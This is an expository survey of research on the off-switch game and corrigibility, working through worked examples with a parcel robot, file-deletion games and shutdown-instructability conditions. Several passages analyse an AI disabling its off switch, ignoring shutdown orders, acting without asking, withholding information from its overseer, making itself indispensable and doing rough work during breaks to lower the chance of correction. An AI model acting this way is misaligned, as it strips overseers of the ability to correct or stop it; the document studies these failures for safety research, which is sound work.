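Suppose the parcel robot has worked out a new way to stack parcels. It thinks the stacking is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, because some of the parcels may be fragile. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person approves the stacking when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The gain from deferring rather than acting is 4, which equals the expected harm she would prevent (0.4 × 10).

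With a rational human, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks that U could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that information has non-negative expected value, since the AI learns the sign of U from her decision. The AI also has no reason to switch itself off, because deferring is at least as good.

All this depends on the person's decision to press being related to U. If the person presses at random with probability 0.3, as in the first parcel example, deferring is worth only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the robot does better by acting. A random press carries no information about U, so a robot that maximises her utility has good reason to protect itself against one, as it would against a lightning strike that cuts the power.

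### How much human error the result allows

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the stacking is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting without asking, so the robot acts without asking if it expects a higher error rate. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the break-even error rate equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. Here the robot is 60 per cent sure the stacking is good, so it defers to anyone it expects to be right more than 60 per cent of the time.

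A confident AI will therefore refuse to defer to a poor judge, and sometimes that is what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad, so it shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

For their formal results, they assume a *noisily rational* human, who lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to 0 she almost never errs, and when it is very high her choice is almost random. With β = 5, she wrongly approves an action worth −10 about 12 per cent of the time and an action worth −1 about 45 per cent of the time, so she is more likely to err when less is at stake.

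They also assume that the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from deference is then

σ² × (average slope of her approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the AI's best guess).

The first term is larger when the AI is less certain about U and when the human's approval responds more sharply to U. The second term is what the AI would lose if the human overruled it at random. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) turned this into an exact threshold in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*: the AI defers if and only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β).

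For example, an AI with μ = 2 and σ = 10 defers to the human as long as β is at most 25. When β is 25, she would approve an action worth −10 about 40 per cent of the time. If σ falls to 1 and μ stays at 2, the AI defers only if β is at most 0.25. At that limit, she would approve an action worth −1 less than 2 per cent of the time.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normal beliefs and this pattern of error are often unnatural. An overseer who is tired or short of time may well make her worst mistakes on the most important decisions. They showed that for any belief and any pattern of error, the AI's choice depends on five numbers:

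- p, the probability that the action is good (U is at least 0);
- G, the average gain if it is good;
- L, the average loss if it is bad;
- r₁, the probability that the human decides correctly if the action is good;
- r₂, the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad.

Five numbers are enough because she has only two options, so any irrationality amounts to some probability of picking the worse one. Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes the exact opposite of the true one, with a chance move deciding which. The AI's options are then worth:

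- switching off: 0;
- acting: pG − (1 − p)L;
- deferring: p × r₁ × G − (1 − p) × (1 − r₂) × L.

(Their theorem as printed has r₂ where the last line of its proof correctly has 1 − r₂, so anyone programming the model should follow the proof.)

Acting beats deferring when p(1 − r₁)G > (1 − p)r₂L, that is, when the good actions she would block are worth more than the harm she would prevent. In the stacking example, with e as the error rate in both cases, this becomes 6e > 4 − 4e, or e > 0.4 as before.

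The formula also covers unequal stakes. Suppose the robot thinks the stacking has a 95 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −100. Acting is worth 4.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, so despite its confidence the robot defers to a person who is wrong up to 34 per cent of the time. If a person approves everything, r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0. Deferring to her is worth exactly as much as acting, so the robot has no reason to preserve or disable her switch.

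### When the AI's model is wrong

These five numbers describe what the AI believes, and it may be mistaken. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that the stacking is good when the evidence supports only 60 per cent, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from deferring, so it acts. At 60 per cent, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5, so the robot loses 3.5 in expectation even though it followed the theory correctly.

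*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a case in which the AI is uncertain and still can't be corrected. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general class of games in which an AI maximises a reward that only the human knows, and the off-switch game is a small example. In Carey's case, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The human knows which it is and tells the AI what to do. In 10 per cent of cases, though, the AI's reward function contains a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

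An AI with this error thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In half of these cases, 5 per cent of the total, the true value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No run of the game can yield more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she does.

Carey then adds a shutdown instruction that the human can give after the AI has started on the risky path. The faulty AI ignores this instruction. It is unsure what the human wants and treats her orders as evidence, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but the evidence bears only on whether continuing is worth 2 or 54, and the AI prefers to continue either way.

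Hard-coding the AI to obey the shutdown instruction solves the problem, at least in this version of the game. The human orders the safe action and tells the AI to shut down if it takes the risky path. That yields 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the AI works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can reach the same reward by a route that prevents her from giving the instruction, it takes that route, and the −2.5 comes back.

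None of this contradicts the original theorem, which assumes that the AI updates correctly from a correct model. Carey argues that people want an off switch for when other safeguards have failed, and a wrong prior or reward function is one such failure. The switch should therefore depend on as little of the system as possible. Carey proposes a small module whose code people could verify. It would override the AI's actions on command, and the AI would have no incentive to remove it. Whether the AI has such an incentive depends on its objective, and in the example it did have an incentive to remove the hard-coded instruction.

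### What obedience costs

Even when the robot's model is correct, always obeying can lose reward. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which the human gives an order every round and the robot either follows it or does something else. The rounds are independent, except that the robot learns more about the human's preferences from each order. The paper measures the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying.

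The optimal robot estimates the human's preferences from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores highest on that estimate. Its autonomy advantage, the expected value it gains over a robot that always obeys, is never negative. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational, so forcing a robot to obey someone who makes mistakes always loses some value.

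In their simulations, with ten possible actions a round, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best for the human. When she made more mistakes, the eventual advantage was larger but took longer to appear, because her orders were noisier evidence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this aspect of the framework is desirable, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a flaw, as Carey argues.

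Milli and colleagues were themselves wary of disobedient robots whose models are wrong. Suppose the parcel robot thinks the person cares only about speed and neatness, and it can stack the parcels in three ways: one fast and neat, one slow and untidy, and one exactly halfway between them on both counts. She orders the middle one because it protects the glassware. Whatever weights the robot gives to speed and neatness, one of the extremes scores at least as high as the middle, so it never has a reason to prefer her choice. Carey's faulty AI has the same problem because no preference it considers possible would make shutdown the best choice.

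In the simulations, robots that were missing features of the human's preferences obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. So a designer who isn't sure what people care about should include too many features in the model rather than too few.

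The robot can also estimate preferences by *maximum likelihood*, adopting those that make the human's orders so far most probable and ignoring any prior belief. When the human is noisily rational, this robot follows her first order whenever any other robot that estimates preferences from her orders would. Using the wrong value for her error parameter β scales all its estimated weights by the same factor, which leaves its choice of action unchanged, whereas the same mistake can change the optimal robot's choice.

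A maximum likelihood robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, so disagreement suggests that its model is missing something. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey for a trial period of ten orders while it calculated what share of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share was well below 1, the robot kept obeying after the trial. This improved its results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them over the long run when no features were missing.

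Carey answers that the test relies on other parts of the model being right. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart, and the human always chooses the better one. The robot predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test, then carries out the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, it will ignore shutdown instructions permanently. The trial period still seems worth having, since missing preferences are probably a common fault, but it can't replace a switch that works independently of the model.

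### Longer games and costly questions

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so an AI that switches off gives up nothing it could have done later. Suppose instead that the parcel robot has ten rounds and several ways to stack, and that it can ignore an instruction to switch off. In the first round it proposes stacking by size, and the person tells it to switch off. It infers that stacking by size is bad, but it may still think there is a 50% chance that stacking by weight would be worth +10 a round. If it sits out the first round and asks in the second whether to stack by weight, it expects 0.5 × 9 × 10 = 45 from the nine rounds left, assuming she answers correctly. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot stays on despite her instruction, although it drops the plan she rejected.

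The robot interprets her instruction this way partly because she had only two replies available. If she could also say "not that, but stay on", a rational person would give that reply whenever stacking by weight was worth trying. So if she still tells the robot to switch off, a robot that believes her to be rational concludes that none of its other ideas is any good, and it no longer gains by staying on. Adding the third reply makes the robot defer again without changing its goal.

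Human error is also harder to contain when the AI plans ahead, because it will ask the human to approve whole plans. If she misjudges each step 5 per cent of the time, independently, and one mistake is enough to make her verdict wrong, she will be wrong about a ten-step plan 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With the original stacking numbers, that error rate is just high enough to make the robot stop asking.

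The robot could ask about one step at a time, which keeps the human's error rate at 5 per cent but takes ten questions, each of which uses some of her time. When the robot is 60 per cent confident about a step, asking gains 4 − 10 × 0.05 = 3.5, so it asks if the time lost is worth less than that. When it is 99 per cent confident, asking even a perfect judge gains only 0.1, so it doesn't ask if the time lost is worth 0.2.

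*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result for a game with separate costs for asking and for overseeing. In its off-switch case, the optimal AI doesn't ask after a signal that would leave the human nothing to do but stop a good proposal. (*The Oversight Game* also concerns when to use limited oversight, but it doesn't rely on the AI being unsure of the human's preferences.)

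The original game treats a robot that acts without asking as failing to defer, which is too strict when asking carries a penalty. A robot that asks permission before every parcel is useless. A model that penalises questions should record separately whether the robot asks before acting and whether it obeys when the human, unprompted, tells it to stop.

### What happens as the AI becomes confident

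The value of asking falls as the AI learns. Here is the stacking example again, with payoffs of +10 and −10 and free questions:

| AI's probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

As the AI becomes more certain, the gain shrinks towards zero. It stays positive if the judge is perfect, but if the judge errs 5 per cent of the time, it disappears once the AI is 95 per cent sure.

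A single approval can be enough for the robot to stop asking. Suppose it starts at 0.6 and the person, who errs 5 per cent of the time, approves the stacking once. By Bayes' rule its probability rises to about 0.97, so the next time the same question comes up it acts without asking. If she now tells it to stop, the two answers cancel out and the probability returns to 0.6. At that probability, switching off is the worst of its three options, worth 0, compared with 2 for carrying on and 5.5 for asking again. A person who has changed her mind, or has just seen a parcel break, would want the second answer to override the first, but the robot gives them equal weight because the model assumes that U is fixed and that her errors are independent.

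Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the AI may also have sources of information other than the human. Suppose the human errs 20 per cent of the time, so that deferring to her is worth 4, while a file of old complaints would give the robot the right answer 95 per cent of the time, so that consulting it is worth 5.5. If the file supports the stacking, the robot is about 97 per cent sure and expects to do better if she cannot stop it. It may therefore prefer to disable the switch, read the file and then decide. Clark concludes that deference depends on the AI's sources of information as well as its calibration.

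Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the general problem *fully updated deference*, and they have raised it as an objection to the work of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about human preferences because it doesn't know the colour, but it is certain that it should make paperclips. As in Carey's game, uncertainty helps only if it covers what the AI has got wrong.

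Defenders of the approach can reply that a well-calibrated AI asks the human exactly when asking is useful. An AI is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the actions it considers 90 per cent likely to be good really are good. If such an AI stops asking, it is because the human's answers would on average make things worse for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues support this with a calculation in which a designer makes the AI less certain than its evidence warrants. The AI then has a stronger incentive to defer but produces less value for the human, and the loss is steeper when it has more possible actions. They conclude that an underconfident AI is ineffective, although an overconfident one is hard to correct.

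The reply is correct for a calibrated AI, but the operators have to establish that the AI is calibrated. A robot that is rightly 99 per cent sure and one that is wrongly 99 per cent sure make the same calculation and stop asking at the same point, so operators can't tell which kind they have from the fact that it has stopped asking. Uncertainty about human preferences is a good basis for deciding when an AI should ask routine questions, but it is weak protection against errors in the AI's own model, because the decision to accept correction depends on the same model.

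### Adding a second AI

The results hold for two AIs only under restrictive conditions. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of two AIs acting together is the sum of what each achieves alone, AIs that would defer individually also defer as a pair. In their counterexample, two AIs run advertising campaigns under one manager, with σ = 1 and β = 1, so that each AI alone defers if its mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, and running both yields a weighted average of the two rather than their sum. Each would defer if the other were off, because deferring is then worth 0.49 and acting 0.48. But when both are active, an AI that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign. The only stable outcome in which neither AI randomises is that both launch without asking. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*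 (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) gives a more hopeful result for an AI that defends a system against an adversary. If the human is fully rational and on the AI's side, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the AI ask her, but if she answers at random, it never strictly prefers asking. The paper also models two AIs that both serve the human but are unsure whether their best moves depend on each other, and finds conditions under which an AI becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. AIs that defer when tested alone may therefore not defer as a group, and a more rational overseer won't necessarily make them easier to correct.

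## Deciding what each side knows and can tell the other

In the off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the proposed action is worth, and the AI knows nothing about it that she doesn't. Few overseers know that much. The person beside the parcel robot may know which customers are in a hurry, while the robot's gripper has detected a crack in a box that she can't see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes only what each player knows. The human is still perfectly rational and the two players still share one payoff, so if the AI avoids shutdown, a bad goal can't be the reason.

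### The File Deletion Game

The game begins with a random draw of the state, after which each player receives a private observation. As in the original game, the AI can act without asking, wait for the human to decide, or switch itself off. Acting without asking counts as disabling the off switch. Asking does not reduce the payoff, there is one round, and both players know the rules and the probabilities. A solution is an *optimal policy pair*, the combination of a human policy and an AI policy with the highest expected payoff.

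In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for the job, which is either legacy code (made for 1.0) or modern code (made for 2.0), and only the AI can tell which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
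|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human can base her decision only on the version number. She stops the code on 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and lets it run on 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The pair's average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting for the human only when the code is modern. She still approves on 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. The legacy column now contributes 3 − 1 and the modern column 5, for an average of 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of strategies, so an AI that wants exactly what the human wants bypasses her half the time.

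The game has only 36 policy pairs (four human policies times nine AI policies), so one can check them all. Among the pairs in which the AI never acts unasked, the best has a payoff of 5/4, and in it the AI switches itself off when it sees legacy code. A rule against acting unasked therefore lowers the best payoff in this game by 1/2. This result depends on how much damage the failure does. If running legacy code on version 2.0 did more than 3 points of damage, the AI would do better to switch itself off than to run the code.

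Garber and colleagues also identify when the original result still holds. A player's observation is *redundant* if it adds no information about the state beyond what the other player has observed. If the AI's observation is redundant, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the AI always waits in some optimal policy pair, even if the human's information is also incomplete. If the human's observation is redundant, the AI never waits in some optimal policy pair. Nayebi later adapted the partially observable game as the setting for a proposed corrigible objective.

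### More information, less deference

When the AI bypasses the human because she can't see enough, showing her more never reduces the best payoff the pair can reach, but it can make the AI defer to her less.

Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
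| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She refuses on 1.x, where running the code is worth −3/4 on average, and approves on 2.0. The AI's best policy is always to wait, and they earn 6/6 = 1. If she sees the whole number instead, she can refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1, and the AI does best to run code A without asking and wait only with code B. The code then runs in every case except the one worth −5, for a payoff of 8/6. If the AI still waited with both types, they would earn at most 7/6.

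Showing the AI less can also make it defer less. In another example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The fix always helps a novice, but it harms an expert if there are few or some bugs and helps her only if there are many. An AI that can count the bugs goes ahead unasked only when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it goes ahead in both cases and waits only when there are few.

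What the players observe determines the combinations of cells in the payoff table in which they can run the action. New information makes new combinations available, and the best of these may require the AI to wait more or less. The theorem about payoffs is reliable, but it doesn't establish how much the AI should defer.

In the theorem, less information means noise added to each player's observation separately, even if a shared random draw determines which kind of noise each gets. The theorem doesn't cover scrambling that mixes the two observations. Suppose each player sees one of two numbers, and the action is good only if the numbers differ. Replacing these observations with a report to the human on whether the numbers differ destroys detail, but it raises the best payoff from 3/4 to 1 because it gives her part of what the AI knew.

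### What the human learns from being asked

A human who knows the AI's policy can learn something from whether it asks. In the File Deletion Game, if the AI asks, she can infer that the code is modern.

In that game the inference makes no difference, since she would refuse on 1.0 and approve on 2.0 anyway. Garber and colleagues test how much the results depend on the inference by studying an "A-unaware" human, who decides from her own observation and ignores what the AI's question implies. Both surprising results above still hold, so signalling alone can't explain them.

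Giving an unaware human more information is not guaranteed to help. Suppose three kinds of job are equally likely. An easy job is worth 1 and a hopeless one −4. A doubtful job is worth 2 if the AI has seen a good sign and −3 if it has seen a bad one, and the signs are equally likely on every job. An unaware human who can tell all three kinds apart refuses doubtful jobs, because they average −1/2, and the pair earns 1/3. If she can only tell hopeless jobs from the rest, she approves the rest. The AI then asks her only after a good sign and otherwise switches itself off, and they earn 1/2. So an AI that is trying to help this human has a reason to hide the difference between easy and doubtful jobs from her. If she understood that the AI asks only after a good sign, she could see everything and they would still earn 1/2, because she would approve the doubtful jobs it asked about.

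*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes a case in which misreading the question leads to an accident. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 to the operator if the rack is sound and −840 if a bracket has given way, which the robot can detect and she can't. She puts the chance of a broken bracket at 30 per cent, so she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead even if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot expects her to approve, so it carries out a retrieval it knows to be dangerous without asking her.

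If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it as soon as it asks. The robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is an operator who would want to stop a dangerous retrieval, so this understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. Her initial estimate of the danger no longer affects whether asking is worthwhile. Without the understanding, she would intervene only if she put the chance of a broken bracket above 34 per cent.

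Part of this failure occurs because the rules only let the robot go ahead or ask. If it could decline, as Garber and colleagues' AI can, it usually would. Going ahead on a broken rack would be better than declining only if the other kind of operator gained more than 840 from it. A modeller who leaves out the option to decline may blame poor communication for an accident that this option would have prevented.

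### A few messages

Garber and colleagues also let each player send one free message after seeing its observation and before anyone acts. If the AI has enough different messages to report everything it sees, then in some optimal pair of policies it always waits. If the human can report everything she sees, then in some optimal pair the AI never waits. In the File Deletion Game, both arrangements raise the payoff to 2, the highest possible. The direction of communication therefore greatly affects how much the AI defers, even when it doesn't affect the payoff.

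With fewer messages, adding one can turn an AI that always asks into one that hardly ever does. Suppose the AI sees one of two rare cases, each with probability 5 per cent, or a common case. The human sees one of four equally likely situations. To keep the numbers readable, each payoff in this table is already multiplied by the probability of its column:

| Human sees | Rare case 1 | Rare case 2 | Common case |
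|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Situation 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The expected payoff is the sum of the cells in which the action happens, divided by four. How the AI behaves depends on how many different messages it can send:

- With one message, which conveys nothing, the AI always waits. The human approves only in situation 4, and they earn 30/4 = 7.5. Acting unasked in the common case would earn 7.375.
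- With two, the AI uses them to tell her which rare case it has seen, and acts unasked in the common case. They earn 39.5/4 = 9.875. If it always waited, the common case would have to share a message with a rare one, and they would earn 9.75.
- With three, every case has its own message. The AI always waits again, and they earn 41.5/4 = 10.375.

The second message thus cuts the share of cases in which the AI waits from 100 per cent to 10. Two messages can label only two cases, and the cheapest way to keep the labels clear is to stop asking about the third. (The printed example has 1 where this table has 1.5. With that entry, always waiting ties with acting unasked at two messages, so the proof needs the small change.)

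Letting the human send messages can make the AI wait for her more often, even though we'd expect it to need to ask less when she can tell it more. In an example from Garber and colleagues, the AI waits in 40 per cent of cases when she can send a one-bit message, and in 20 per cent when she can't. Without the message, it switches itself off in the other 80 per cent of cases and never acts unasked, whereas it acts unasked in 20 per cent of cases with the message. Their measure counts only how often the AI waits, so it can make a cautious AI that switches itself off look as resistant as one that disables the switch.

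### Telling the AI what one prefers

A human can tell an AI about her preferences as well as her situation. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this as a *signalling game*, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed one responds. Here the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options. In the paper's example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter, for instance preferring 6.5 units to 3.5 and 7 to 5.

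The robot uses the list to estimate her utility for every amount of butter. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best estimate for each amount and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The robot can then switch from her usual recipe to a new one, keep the usual one or let her decide.

As in the original game, letting a rational human decide is optimal whenever the robot is at all uncertain about her utility. If the robot is certain, letting her decide is as good as the best alternative. This result fits Garber and colleagues' condition, since the robot knows nothing about the recipes that would help her choose.

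A human of *bounded rationality* makes random errors, much like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' noisily rational human. A robot that is certain of her utility then never defers to her, and one that is uncertain defers only under a further condition. Let m be the new recipe's estimated advantage over the old one, s the standard deviation of that estimate, and σ the size of the random error in her judgement of each recipe. Compared with keeping the old recipe, deferring is worth

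mΦ(m/r) + (s²/r)φ(m/r), where r = √(s² + 2σ²).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Switching at once is worth m. For m = 1, deferring is worth:

| Robot's uncertainty (s) | Rational human (σ = 0) | Human with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.26 |

The robot defers when the entry is above 1. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to an error-prone human, but not sufficient. At s = 0.5, the robot is uncertain and still doesn't defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a human who makes no random errors but can't rank two options that are close in value.

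A more informative list makes s smaller. At s = 0.5, even a rational human adds only 0.004, so a very small penalty for asking is enough to make the robot switch recipes without consulting her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalise communication with the robot.

They also argue that the human has no reason to lie, because the robot is trying to maximise her utility. They allow an exception when a random error reverses her preference in a single round, and leave repeated play to future work. (An AI whose interests differ from the human's may well have reason to mislead her, which requires a model of persuasion and manipulation.)

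In 1,000 simulated games, each with a list of 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and it made little difference which approximation they used. The paper gives this as a reason not to build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. The simulation mainly illustrates the theorem, since a robot with a single estimate behaves as if it were certain. Like the original game, this one has no move that would distinguish a robot that doesn't ask from one that wouldn't stop when told to.

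### Choosing an information structure

A modeller can start by listing what each player could observe about the consequences of the action, then crossing out whatever the other player also sees. If one list is then empty, the redundancy result already determines whether the AI needs to wait, and the modeller can't learn anything more about private information from the model. A coding assistant and its user can each observe something the other doesn't, so a model of them needs private information on both sides. The size of the channel should also be realistic. If a user reads only one line of a long report, the AI can in effect send very few distinct messages.

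The modeler must also choose how the human interprets a question from the AI. The fully rational human infers everything that the AI's policy implies, which is a reasonable assumption for a trained operator with an agreed protocol. An ordinary user is probably closer to the unaware human. Solving the game for both types of human shows whether the AI's deference depends on an understanding that the players may not have.

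Solving the game can be difficult. With 20 possible observations for each player, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ pairs of policies. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Without messages, however, one can take each human policy in turn and find the AI's best reply one observation at a time. With 20 human observations, this takes only about a million passes.

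Improving each player's policy in turn until neither changes can produce a suboptimal pair of policies. In the File Deletion Game, suppose the human approves only when the version is 1.0 and the AI asks only about legacy code. They earn 3/4, less than half the optimum, yet neither can improve the result by changing only their own policy.

Several symptoms suggest that the information structure or the solution is wrong:

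| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The AI always waits, or never does, whatever the payoffs | One player's observation is redundant, or a channel can carry everything | Give each player something private and limit the messages |
| The pair earns less when the human sees more | She ignores what the AI's question implies, or the program has missed the optimum | Let her draw the inference, and check every pair in a small version |
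| The AI waits less but never acts unasked | It is switching itself off | Count all three moves separately |
| A small change in one payoff reverses the result | Two policy pairs are nearly tied | List the near-optimal pairs as well |

The AI's own observations may also be wrong, which none of these games allows for. Suppose the AI in the File Deletion Game sometimes misreads the type of code without knowing it. Always waiting would do better than its usual policy only if it misread the code more than 37.5 per cent of the time. If the crash were worth −50 instead of −5, an error rate of 6 per cent would be enough. The optimal policy for an AI that reads the code perfectly is the same in both versions, so solving the game as written would not reveal this difference.

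## Representing persuasion, manipulation and force

In the games of private information, the AI had the same objective as the human, so it had no separate goal to advance by misleading her. Once their objectives differ, the modeller has to decide how the AI can influence or override her choice. Force is easy to model because it fixes the outcome whatever she does. Persuasion and manipulation are harder because both work through her own decision. Published models represent them through the rules of the game, a causal diagram, the AI's objective, or the choice of what to tell her.

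### Influence written into the rules

Turner's painted room has the influence built into its rules. When an AI persuades a human rather than manipulating her, her action still depends on what she wants. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* illustrates this with a shopper choosing shoes. After hearing honest arguments, she buys red shoes if she likes red and blue shoes if she likes blue. If she buys red shoes regardless of which color she likes, the AI has manipulated her.

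A modeller can turn this into a test by fixing the AI's policy, running the game once for each thing the human might want, and comparing what she does. Suppose she gets 1 for shoes in the colour she likes and 0 otherwise. If the AI argues honestly, she can get 1 whichever colour she likes. If it makes her buy red regardless, she gets 1 if she likes red and 0 if she likes the other colour, or 0.5 on average. Turner also describes manipulation as lowering what the human can achieve across a wide range of goals. The test only works if the model includes several goals, because the manipulative AI looks harmless if every shopper likes red.

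Turner adds a separate condition, that persuasion introduces true facts without filtering them. An AI that mentions only the drawbacks of blue shoes might dissuade a shopper who slightly prefers blue but not one who loves it. The purchase still depends on the shopper's taste, but the AI has filtered the facts.

In the painted room, some human policy always withstands persuasion. One reader suggested replacing this yes-or-no assumption with a degree of accessibility, equal to 1 divided by the expected effort of finding a policy and switching to it. Suppose the person beside the parcel robot can check its claims by reading a log in two minutes. If the robot pads the log until reading it takes two hours, she can still check the claims, but checking is 60 times less accessible if effort is measured in time.

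The online author tailcalled raised a more basic objection, that "anything that you forget to define as manipulation is fully up for grabs", which is close to Soares and colleagues' worry about penalties for deception. In the parcel robot example, the expected reward was 7 for leaving the button alone and 8.5 for misleading the person. If the modeller subtracts 3 for misleading statements, the second figure falls to 5.5 and the robot stops misleading her. But suppose the robot can also do its roughest work during her breaks, which nobody listed as manipulation. This reduces its reward by 0.2 and lowers the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.15. The expected reward is then 0.85 × 10 − 0.2 = 8.3, so the robot prefers this to leaving the button alone.

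Turner replied that he was proposing a measurement, not a solution. That is a fair defence of the painted room, where the list of actions is complete because he designed the environment. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to use such a list as a safeguard.

### A causal diagram with two AI decisions

Carey and Everitt avoid listing manipulative acts by looking at what happens to the human's request. Their shutdown problem is a chain of five variables:

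D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The variables, in order, are the AI's first decision (D₁), which can influence the human; her request (H); the AI's decision whether to obey (D₂); whether the system actually shuts down (S); and the human's utility (U). An arrow means that one variable can affect the next, and a particular model can add more variables and arrows. The human chooses her request by a fixed rule based on what she observes, and this rule need not be rational.

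An AI policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1. This must hold even for requests she would not normally make.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever carrying on is worse for her in expectation than shutdown, given the information she has and what the AI will actually do.
- *Caution*: shutting the AI down would leave her with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

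Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility is then at least 0. She asks for shutdown, and gets it, whenever carrying on would be worse given what she knows. So on average she does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

Caution is meant to stop the AI from making itself indispensable. Suppose the parcel robot takes over the building's heating, so that shutting it down would be worth −20 to the person and letting it continue would be worth −5. Even if she is vigilant and the robot is obedient, she has no reason to press the button, so she ends up with −5.

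To count as vigilant, the human must request shutdown in every case where she ought to. She may also request it too often, so someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant. The proof fails if she misses even one kind of case. If she misses one case in 1,000 and the AI does 10,000 units of harm in it, the average harm is 10 units. Whether an AI is shutdown instructable therefore depends on the particular human, and a policy that qualifies with an alert operator may not qualify with a tired one.

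Checking vigilance also requires knowing the human's true utility function, which is a serious practical limit. Carey and Everitt note that anyone who knew that function could build an AI to maximise it. They suggest that debates between AI advisers, or tools for detecting lies inside a model, might bring a real overseer closer to vigilance.

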